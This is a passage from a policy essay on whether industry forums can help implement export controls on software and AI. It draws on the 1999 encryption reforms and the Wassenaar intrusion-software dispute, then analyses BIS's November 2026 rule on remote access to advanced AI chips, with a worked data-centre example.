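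A 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, about 72 quadrillion. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find such a key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same machine 2<sup>72</sup> times as long. Foreign customers could see that longer keys were more secure, and companies outside the United States were starting to offer them.

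The government created the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption in April 1997. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), the subcommittee had nearly 40 members, drawn from exporters, manufacturers, privacy groups and law enforcement, and met six times in 1999. It had working groups on US law, international questions and technology, according to the subcommittee's summary of its April 1998 open session (1998).

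In July 1999 the subcommittee agreed on ten recommendations, which Hettinga (1999) forwarded to a cryptographers' mailing list in *PECSENC Recommendations on Crypto Export*. The members wanted the government to allow exports of mass-market products with 128-bit keys, create a licence-free zone of countries that posed no significant concern, and abolish the reports that exporters had to file. They also wanted it to exempt programs that contain no encryption of their own but use encryption supplied by other software, such as the operating system. An engineer would see that controlling such programs could restrict much ordinary office software.

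Young (1999), in *PECSENC Report Up*, published a message from the subcommittee's chairman, William Crowell, who ran the security company Cylink. He wrote that the export bureau had received the recommendations in July and that the Commerce Secretary was getting them on 25 August. In Slashdot's *WH Panel Calls for Crypto Export Reform*, Crowell explained that Vice President Gore had promised to consider further liberalisation, and that the members wanted officials to have their advice while doing so.

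On 16 September the administration announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most users after a single technical review, except in a few countries it linked to terrorism. It kept a separate process for sales to foreign governments and militaries. It also simplified the reports but did not abolish them, so the subcommittee got much, but not all, of what it had asked for.

The subcommittee does not deserve most of the credit. Officials had been in intensive talks with industry since March 1998. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the restrictions on encryption source code violated free speech, and more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The controls were also hard to defend because they required so much paperwork for each sale they stopped. In the 1999 fiscal year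 the government processed 1,749 applications for encryption exports and denied 20, or about 1%, though the controls may have deterred some firms from applying.

Companies knew how people bought and built software, so they could explain to officials that a mass-market product would spread beyond the sector allowed to have it, and that a firm selling through shops and downloads could not name its users in a report. The Bureau of Export Administration credits industry with "valuable input on its business models and practices" during the drafting of the new rules. Officials needed no such help with cryptography, since the National Security Agency (NSA) knew more about it than any company. Industry had made its larger argument, that the controls were futile, for years before the subcommittee existed. The government rejected it for so long because it weighed police access differently, and no forum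 on implementation could have settled that disagreement.

Software firms still live with a version of the 1999 bargain, in an exception to the licensing rules called License Exception ENC. After BIS last simplified the scheme substantially, in 2021, it worked roughly as follows:

- A firm classifies many ordinary products itself and sends BIS and the NSA a list of them once a year. Most mass-market products no longer have to be on the list.
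- For more sensitive products, such as encryption toolkits and some network equipment, it submits a classification request and generally waits 30 days before exporting to most countries.
- For some of these it also reports its sales twice a year.

A patch or new release does not require a fresh classification if the encryption functions stay the same. This is important for AI because it let BIS regulate products that changed every month without reviewing them that often.

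### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. One member had proposed this in 2012 with the European spyware sellers Hacking Team, Gamma and Vupen in mind. *Wassenaar* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), the record of a January 2016 hearing, contains the fullest account of what went wrong.

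The negotiators defined "intrusion software" as software that secretly gets into a device and then takes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone with an infected phone would then have been carrying a controlled item. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because engineers often need a working example of an attack to fix a flaw in a program, and an explanation of how the attack works could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

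Commerce had consulted industry before agreeing to the control. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary responsible for it, testified that officials had shown the idea to the relevant technical advisory committees, which "didn't have any objection". Everyone seems to have thought that it would affect only a few products. Commerce staff began to suspect that it reached much further only when they started writing the American regulation, so they took the unusual step of publishing a draft for comment.

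The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) issued the draft on 20 May and gave the public two months to respond. Commerce received more than 260 comments, and Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* quotes Wolf as calling "virtually all" of them negative. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the language was vague and overbroad and that BIS's later clarifications did not help. According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, Symantec, FireEye, Cisco and Google criticised the draft, and Commerce withdrew it in late July.

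In January 2016, Symantec, which sold security software, testified that it held fewer than a dozen export licences and estimated that it would need at least 1,000 more under the draft rule, each taking an average of six months to prepare. Iain Mulholland of VMware, then the world's fourth-largest software company, described how his firm had repaired one flaw. The researcher who found it was in Poland and his parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and its programmers were in India. Mulholland said the draft rule would have required separate licences from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada, plus several for foreign colleagues in the same American office, and an attacker could have gone on using the flaw while VMware waited for them.

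These companies had an interest in making the rule look bad, and Symantec's thousand licences was a preliminary count. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued instead that the controls did not restrict research on software exploits or their sale. A State Department official pointed out that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". The unusual breadth of the American draft partly explains the difference. EFF (2015) noted that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting, whereas the American one could be read to include it. Still, the objections are hard to dismiss as lobbying, because the Department of Homeland Security, which had no product to sell, also wanted the government to re-examine the rule's merits.

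Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, told the hearing that industry's reaction had surprised her. She said that with the information she had by then, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016). She had not known that people who respond to cyberattacks exchange dangerous code across borders every day, often without knowing who will open the message. VMware's address for reporting flaws, for instance, went to a rotating team, half of whom were foreign nationals or outside the United States.

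The government therefore consulted industry in time, but apparently consulted the wrong people. The advisory committees' members knew export control and their own companies' products, but probably few of them had ever handled an attack in progress. Wolf drew much the same conclusion and said he planned to recruit more experts in the subject. Meeting more often with the same people would not have helped.

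Correcting the mistake took years, because any change needed the consent of all 41 members. By the end of February 2016 the administration had decided to seek a renegotiation and had put removal of the technology control on the agenda, according to Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control*. Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, joined the US delegation as a technical expert. The talks that year achieved little, but in December 2017 the members agreed on a narrower text. It exempts technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also covers only systems for the "command and control" of intrusion software, in wording quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The earlier text covered anything that operated or communicated with such software, so it could include defenders'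 tools, which may communicate with malware but seldom command it.

The United States adopted the revised control through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), with a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations. Mayer Brown (2021), another law firm, attributes the revised rule to BIS's repeated attempts to reflect comments from American companies and researchers. After a final delay, recorded in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. In the meantime, the control had little effect on Hacking Team, one of the companies that inspired it. Italy had licensed its exports, and the company's leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan.

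### Do products change too fast for a committee?

A US technical advisory committee meets quarterly, or about every 13 weeks, and the leading AI model would typically change once or twice between meetings. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the leading model with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports Epoch's finding that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a committee met every 120 days, the minimum frequency in McCaul's bill, the lead would usually change twice between meetings.

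The comparison is easy to misuse because a change of leader means only that one company has edged past another, and the steps have become smaller as they have become more frequent. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed in front for about a year, but that would not have given a committee in 2023 less to discuss. A compliance officer's duties change if a model can do something newly dangerous or if the company starts to offer it in a new way, not because a rival's model scores two points higher. Such changes are rarer than releases, although a developer can also cause one by altering a hosted model without renaming it.

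The encryption rules show that officials and companies can agree in advance on a test for which changes require a new classification, and each firm can then apply it to its own releases between meetings. Choosing the test is much harder for AI, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after weeks of testing, whereas an engineer knows when she has replaced an encryption algorithm. A forum could still be useful, but it would need a better test and staff who can answer questions between meetings.

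Designing a new chip takes years, but chip makers, like software firms, can modify an existing product much faster than a regulator can amend a threshold. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection between chips that put it outside the rule. BIS took until October 2023 to close the gap.

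RUSI's *Acting Responsibly in Cyberspace*, a 2025 commentary that grew out of a report by the defence company BAE Systems, recommends export control to the cyber industry as one of the defence sector's most useful legal tools. BAE's own products stay in service for decades, but the commentary says the model will "have to operate differently" in the cyber industry because the technology is still changing so quickly.

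### When a login is the export

The moment of export is usually obvious for a manufacturer, but for software it depends on the country. Bromley and Maletta interviewed licensing officials and compliance officers for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (2018), their report, found that EU members disagreed about something as common as cloud storage.

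An engineering firm might put controlled design files on a server in Singapore for a colleague to open in Brazil. Germany treated moving the files to a server outside the EU as an export, and giving the colleague access might also have been a controlled act. Britain, then still an EU member, considered only the reader's location. The Netherlands did the same if the server was secure, and expected end-to-end encryption. British officials did not accept that such encryption removed the need to comply. Governments have changed some of these rules since 2018, but the study shows how differently countries could apply the same regulation.

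The strongest argument for including software firms in a forum is that companies were asking for the kind of advice a forum can write. Bromley and Maletta recommended detailed guidelines on cloud computing and more targeted material for particular sectors. They also found that existing guidance varied in quality. A 2016 EU note on encryption gave no concrete examples of controlled systems, whereas Germany's licensing office had published examples of both controlled and uncontrolled technology. Dutch guidance gave a rule that compliance officers can use, under which describing a technology over the telephone was controlled only if the listener could reproduce it from the description.

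The SIPRI study also warns against treating software as a wholly separate case. The test for whether a manual contains controlled technology is the same whether the manual is printed or emailed, and manufacturers routinely send drawings and instructions across borders. In past weapons programmes, software and technical data often achieved little without skilled people and physical parts. This is much more reassuring about missile drawings than about a hacking tool, which works as soon as someone runs it.

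Few manufacturers can control a product after sale as closely as a seller that hosts its software. Such a seller can record every login, change the product overnight and cut off a customer altogether, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its newest models after the "is informed" letter of June 2026. A toolmaker cannot recall a milling machine from Shanghai, although some makers fit devices that lock the machine if anyone moves it. A software seller loses its advantage when the customer downloads a complete copy, and hosting does not give it full protection either. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that attackers can extract training data from a model, or train an imitation of it, just by using it over the internet. Control therefore depends largely on whether the seller keeps the product or hands it over, and the software industry contains sellers of both kinds.

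### Customers the seller has never met

A software company may have millions of customers, most of whom it knows only by an email address, while a toolmaker may have a few hundred and its technicians visit many of them.

Cloud providers can screen their customers to some extent. They take payment details, check names against sanctions lists and watch for signs of fraud, and customers who want to rent thousands of processors normally have to negotiate a contract with a salesperson. The checks are weaker for small accounts, and a bank card does not identify a company's ultimate owner. Providers also tend to know more about who is paying than about what the customer is doing. One company representative told the SIPRI researchers that most cloud providers "will not take responsibility" for whether the data in their clouds complies with export controls. A forum made up only of cloud providers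 might conclude that the duty belongs to the customer, so it would need to include some customers too.

Many manufacturers sell through distributors, so they also have trouble identifying end users, though less than software firms do. A chip designer may know the company that builds its chips into servers but not the company that runs the servers.

In both earlier disputes, officials eventually gave up trying to check everyone. The 1999 policy let most users have strong encryption and kept closer review for foreign governments and militaries. The exception for intrusion tools likewise puts tighter limits on government customers in many countries than on ordinary businesses in friendly ones. Rules like these are easier to follow because a firm can recognise a foreign ministry more easily than it can investigate a million unknown customers. They work less well if the dangerous customer is an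 individual or hides behind an ordinary company, a common worry about AI.

### No customs officer sees the transfer

When a machine leaves the country, a customs officer can compare it with the paperwork. Officers open only a small share of shipments, but exporters do not know which ones will be opened. Downloads do not pass through customs, and the SIPRI study found that electronic transfers often leave no clear physical trace. A licence may require the company to keep records, but the Dutch customs authorities doubted that they could tell whether a company's data were genuine.

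If nobody can catch a software firm that ignores a forum's advice, I think that is mostly a reason to have forums. Some people argue the opposite, that forums cannot work for software because firms would have no reason to follow the advice.

If a government cannot inspect the transfers, it depends on companies' own procedures and so has more reason to help write them. Bromley and Maletta also conclude that controls on such transfers rely on a high level of awareness and self-regulation among affected firms.

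Once officials suspect a violation, they can search contracts, payments and internal messages. Italy requires companies that transfer controlled technology through cloud systems to use trackable access procedures. Britain encourages exporters to use open licences, which cover many transfers at once, and sends inspectors to check that holders are complying with the terms. A hosted service gives these inspectors better evidence than a toolmaker's paper records, because its logs can show what each account did after the sale. But the company keeps the logs itself. A forum could help by settling what the logs should contain and how long companies should keep them, while leaving inspectors to check their accuracy.

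Software firms can also move work abroad more easily than manufacturers such as machine-tool companies, which would have to move a factory. Germany required a separate licence for each of Gamma's exports of intrusion software, and the company reportedly moved that work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it is hard to know whether the licences were the reason.

### Firms without compliance staff

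Wolf (2016) told the House small-business committee, a month after the intrusion-software hearing, that "unless those affected by the regulations understand them, they cannot comply with them." A start-up with 20 programmers may have no one whose job is to understand the regulations. The RUSI commentary describes a cyber industry made up of many small and medium-sized businesses, and reports that many firms have no written policy on responsible behaviour. It suggests having experienced companies help younger ones, as large exporters at Wiesbaden offered to do.

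A software company's size is a poor guide to the size of its licensing department, however. VMware had more than 18,000 employees in 2016, and Symantec was also large but had needed fewer than a dozen licences. Neither had a reason to build a big licensing department. The leading AI developers are in a similar position, with plenty of money and little history of applying for licences. They can hire experienced people from chip companies and law firms within months, and they have a strong incentive to do so now that BIS has shown it will restrict their models.

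Small firms and individuals are harder to reach. Mulholland doubted that a lone researcher would apply for several licences just to report a flaw, and thought some would sell it on the underground market instead. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *The Militarization of Technology*, find that new ways of producing military equipment are widening the range of companies and research institutes involved. Few of these will send anyone to a quarterly meeting, but they might read a two-page answer to a common question if someone who attended wrote it.

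### Four kinds of company

The contrast between software and manufacturing hides large differences within each. The table gives typical cases, and individual companies will differ.

| | Machine-tool maker | Chip designer | Cloud provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A machine, with manuals and software | Chips, often inside another firm's servers | Use of distant computers | Use of a hosted model, or a full copy if the weights are open |
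| How often it changes | Every few years | New designs about yearly, variants within months | Continuously | Every few months, with smaller updates between |
| What the seller knows about the user | Usually the buyer and the site | The first buyer, often not the last | The account holder, and more about large customers | The account and its requests if hosted, almost nothing if downloaded |
| What the seller can do later | Refuse parts and service | Withhold support and updates | Suspend the account | Restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but not a downloaded one |
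| Experience of export licences | Long, though thin in small firms | Long, and intense since 2022 | Mixed | Short |

A chip designer delivers its product as a toolmaker does but changes it at closer to a software company's pace. Cloud providers and developers that host their own models have nearly the same problems and remedies, but developers that publish their weights share few of them. Putting all AI companies on one committee could therefore repeat the failure of 2013, with members approving a rule that affects people who are not present.

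The SIPRI study proposed grouping universities and companies by the kind of controlled technology they handle, which is a better approach than grouping them by sector. For AI, this might mean one working group for firms that sell access and another for firms that ship or publish complete products, with some members in both. Each group would need operational staff, such as those who investigate suspicious accounts, as well as the lawyers who usually attend.

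### What rivals may discuss

Any such group brings competitors together, and competition law limits what they can say to each other. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar prohibition. Rivals may not use a meeting about export control to fix prices or divide up customers. They can also break these laws by exchanging sensitive information, such as planned prices or launch dates, if it helps them avoid competing.

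Companies may lobby the government together without breaking American antitrust law, but the protection has limits. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. They argued that this was a form of lobbying because many governments adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Guidance from an implementation forum could become law in much the same way, so a company that used it to shut out a competitor might have to defend itself in court, even if an official was present.

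Much of what a forum needs to discuss is safe under antitrust law. Members can ask officials what "knowledge" means, describe how a past customer disguised its ownership, and compare ways of storing logs. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information differs from information about prices or business plans. A 2015 law on sharing threat information also includes an antitrust exemption, but it covers cyber threats and not customer checks in general.

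Agreements to act together are the difficult cases. Suppose three model developers share information and find that the same suspicious company has accounts with all of them. Each developer can decide independently to close the company's account. If they agree that none will serve the company, its lawyers may call this a group boycott, and a court would probably have to weigh the security benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay releasing models with a certain capability would be even riskier. When the lead changes every seven weeks, a month's delay is valuable to whichever firm is behind, and launch dates are among the most sensitive topics these companies could discuss.

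Firms can reduce the antitrust risk by having a lawyer approve the agenda and stop any discussion that strays from it. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The procedure is elaborate, however, for a group whose main aim is to write a handbook.

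When a customer seems suspicious, the simplest course is to let officials decide. Each developer reports what it has seen to BIS without consulting the others. If BIS then puts the customer on the Entity List or sends the developers "is informed" letters, they can all stop supplying what the restriction covers because the law requires it, without any agreement among themselves.

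## Chips and rented computing power

An implementation forum should be more likely to work for chips than for any other part of AI. An AI chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones, and engineers can measure how fast each one is. Renting out a chip's computing power is harder to control, because the chip stays where it is and the customer may be anywhere. BIS's rule of November 2026 covers both sales and rentals, and suppliers will find the sales requirements much easier to follow than the rental ones.

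### Why chips suit a forum

Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that American controls cover, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so a fairly small meeting could include most of the supply chain. These companies have applied for export licences for years, and some chip firms have had employees on BIS's advisory committees.

Chip controls can also rely on things that officials and firms can count. Under the due-diligence procedures that BIS issued in January 2025, a chip foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, which brings them under the strictest controls. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists the ways to overcome this presumption. One is for BIS to have approved the chip's designer. Another is for an eligible foundry or packaging company to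 verify the number of transistors, which it can do without judging anyone's intentions.

The main American measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

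The formula includes bit length because chips do short, imprecise calculations faster than long ones. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, but each is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts, so a designer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its slowest mode.

The November rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 for "aggregate TPP", the sum for all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a group of 758 exceeds the threshold. BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) did this for several products. A group exceeds it with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 574 of AMD's MI325X. B200s also come in racks of 72, and five racks exceed the threshold. A forum could publish a table of these counts almost immediately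 and update it whenever a new chip came out.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, concerns a practice that developed under the earlier controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review, companies built data centres in neighbouring countries to meet this demand, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

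The rule's central measure is an end-use control. A supplier of advanced chips or servers needs a licence if it "knows" that the foreign data centre it is supplying provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran (here, "covered companies"). BIS will review applications case by case. The control does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country.

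The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", including sites connected only digitally, so a supplier cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's example is a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies them to it.

A supplier must check, and keep a record of, whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls a customer. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier has "knowledge" unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, which requires a licence even though no chips have moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To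 Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

The rule excludes computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content.

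BIS based the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP). A chip maker's sales staff already have most of this information.

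Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, if they want to continue. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January, so an operator that asks for clarification on the last day will have 29 days before it needs a licence.

### Who wrote it

BIS issues export rules, and its engineers normally work out the technical details. But according to BIS's press release (2026), this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

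Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions advice from a technical advisory committee. A committee could still have seen a draft in closed session, despite the cancelled meetings of late 2025. The rule lists one contact for technical questions, the director of BIS's division for AI, computers and telecommunications.

Forums cannot solve some of the problems with the rule. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. Only Congress or a court can settle that, and in the meantime companies have to decide what to ask their customers.

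### Customer checks before the rule

In February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* advised data centres, their customers and their suppliers that the US government already expected "risk-based compliance and due diligence" from them in exchange for access to controlled chips.

The government had also started to write such checks into its licensing policy. For certain chips going to China, the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It also requires independent testing of the chips' performance before they leave the United States. Compliance managers could disagree in good faith about whether a customer check was rigorous, whereas a laboratory can report a chip's performance as a number.

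### One data centre with five customers

A hypothetical data centre in Finland rents out 2,400 H100s to five customers. Finland is not one of the five countries, so only the end-use control matters. One customer, a university, wants to expand, and the operator orders 500 more chips for it. The chip supplier asks the operator who else uses the building.

| Customer | Chips | TPP | What is unclear |
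|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish university | 800 | 12,665,600 | Nothing |
| Game studio registered in Singapore, with a parent company in Shenzhen | 400 | 6,332,800 | How the operator should count busy periods |
| Irish AI start-up, 30% owned by a Beijing investment fund | 600 | 9,499,200 | Whether the fund's stake matters |
| German reseller that rents out chips by the hour | 300 | 4,749,600 | Who its users are |
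| Chinese online shop that uses the chips to recommend products | 300 | 4,749,600 | Whether the exclusion applies |

The university's chips may need a licence even though they seem harmless. The control, as National Law Review quotes it, depends on whether the data centre as a whole provides too much computing power to covered companies, so the supplier's answer about the university depends on the other four customers.

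**Ownership.** The game studio is a covered company because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, though an operator that looked only at the contract would see just its Singapore registration. The start-up's status is less clear. The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the supplier's checks must also cover "direct or indirect ownership or control". Holland & Knight think this may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. A fund with 30% of the shares might control the start-up if it appoints most of the directors, or it might have no influence at all.

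Companies may soon have to apply a second ownership test. The Affiliates Rule, which covers firms at least half owned by listed companies, was due to return in November, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended its suspension through 10 January 2027. An operator could conclude that the start-up passes one test and still not know about the other.

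Joint guidance would have to state which documents the operator should collect (for example, a company-register extract and a signed list of shareholders), how far up the chain of owners to look, and how often to check again. It would also have to say whether a minority stake makes a customer a covered company or only means the operator should ask more questions. A short list of worked cases, including a fund that owns 30% of a customer but has no directors on its board, would probably help more than another definition.

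**Resellers.** The operator knows the German reseller but not the reseller's customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, but doesn't explain how an operator two contracts away could find out. Guidance might recommend that the operator's contract require the reseller to make the same checks and report how much capacity it rents to covered companies. If the reseller refuses, the operator could count all 300 chips as used by covered companies.

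Together, the studio and the reseller have 700 chips with a TPP of 11,082,400, so the data centre would stay below the threshold even if all the reseller's users were Chinese. If the start-up's chips also count, the total is 1,300 and the supplier needs a licence.

But it isn't clear that the operator should add the customers together. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to the computing power that covered companies receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to what the data centre provides to "a" covered company. If the threshold applied to each customer separately, the supplier could ship, because each doubtful customer has fewer than 758 chips. The rule is meant to stop covered companies from getting large amounts of computing power, and a combined total would make it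 harder for them to evade the threshold by renting through several subsidiaries. Only BIS can decide this, but it could do so in one sentence of guidance.

TPP measures speed, so it does not account for how long a customer uses the chips. Suppose the studio normally has 400 chips but borrows another 100 for a weekend. With the reseller's 300, covered companies might then have 800 chips, which is above the threshold, but they would stay below it if the operator may average over a month.

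The choice matters because a customer's average can stay low despite a short burst of heavy use, while a steady rental just below the threshold can do far more computing. Seven hundred chips running for a year do about 160 times as much computing as 800 chips running for a weekend. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those 700 chips would perform roughly 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about two-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A threshold in TPP therefore does more to limit how quickly a company can train a model than to prevent it from training one.

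A forum could not replace TPP with a better measure, since that would require a new rule, but it could recommend how to count chips. One simple method would be to count the most chips that the contracts allow covered companies to use at the same time. An inspector could check this figure against the contracts and logs. This method would be unfair to a customer that reserves chips but rarely uses them, though that customer could reserve fewer.

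**Linked sites.** Suppose the operator has a second site in Sweden, where the studio rents another 100 chips. If the sites are linked, covered companies may again have 800 chips. The rule's definition, as quoted by Legal 500, covers sites that use networks to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Many operators copy data between sites as a backup, but training one model across two countries requires a much faster connection and special software. The word "and" suggests that backups alone do not link two sites, but a cautious supplier might not rely on that reading.

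Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for covered companies from everyone else's. The guidance would have to explain what counts as separation. A different building with no connection would presumably be enough, but a software setting is much less certain to qualify, since the operator could change it in a minute. Network engineers could describe several common arrangements and ask BIS to classify each one.

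The online shop's chips fall outside the control as long as the shop uses them only to recommend products. If it also uses them at night to write product descriptions, it loses the exclusion, because any system that generates text falls outside the definition, as A&O Shearman note. The operator would therefore have to know what software its customer runs, which many customers would rather not disclose. It is also unclear whether the operator may subtract the shop's 300 chips when other covered companies use the same building for other purposes. If it may not, the combined total for the studio, the reseller and the shop could be 1,000 chips and a TPP of 15,832,000.

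The 90-day deadline for an operator's existing customers applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume, which the rule does not define for this purpose. A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume that it means more than 12,000,000 TPP. They also refer to a 90-day "application window", but the rule requires an operator to obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it. It is unclear whether an operator whose application is still pending on 17 February must disconnect its existing customers that day.

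Once BIS had answered these questions, the rest of the guidance could fit into a standard statement of a few pages. The operator would give the largest capacity available to covered companies, list its linked sites and describe its ownership checks. The operator may not want to hand its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its rivals, so an independent auditor could examine the list and confirm the total. The supplier would keep the statement in case BIS asked what the supplier had known.

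### Approving the data centre instead

The United States used to have a programme that would have spared the supplier much of this work. In 2024 BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to cover data centres. If BIS approved an operator after a demanding review of its physical and computer security, American exporters could send it listed chips under one general authorisation. This replaced many individual licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

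BIS split the programme into two versions in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one version let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres in most of the world under a single approval. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The other version let companies from a wider group of countries build in specified places up to a specified size. BIS split the programme partly because one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips or use them.

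The November rule abolished the data-centre programme when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, although BIS kept the general scheme for other trusted buyers. Under the programme, BIS would have judged an operator once and every supplier could have relied on its decision, though customer checks would still have been necessary. Now each supplier has to judge the operator's checks for itself. Two suppliers can reach different conclusions about the same data centre, and the operator could order from the less careful one.

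Joint guidance could restore part of what the programme offered if suppliers agreed to accept the same statement from an operator. But a supplier that relied on a standard form would still be responsible for its own "knowledge", so the guidance could not restore the legal protection.

### A year without an answer

The events before November give some idea of what happens when nobody answers companies' questions. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if they received the chips in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule then rewrote much of the surrounding text. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. Morrison Foerster describe a "lack of clarity" that began with the announcement.

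The government took about a year to settle one of the main questions, whether it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed in "unusual weekend guidance" in May 2026 that it would. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. It was unclear how many chips the exporters had sent to these Chinese-headquartered companies during that year.

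The May guidance dealt with companies that receive chips. The rules on renting computing power remained uncertain until November, when BIS stated in the rule's preamble that the 2023 requirement had always covered chips exported for a data centre in which a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Few companies had expected this interpretation. BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

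In 2024, a supplier might have sent servers to a Malaysian data centre knowing that a Chinese company would rent 60% of the capacity. Its lawyers would have found two BIS opinions, from 2009 and 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and might well have advised that it needed no licence. Two years later, the supplier would have learned that BIS disagreed. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", but the supplier would still have to decide whether to report itself or risk a penalty.

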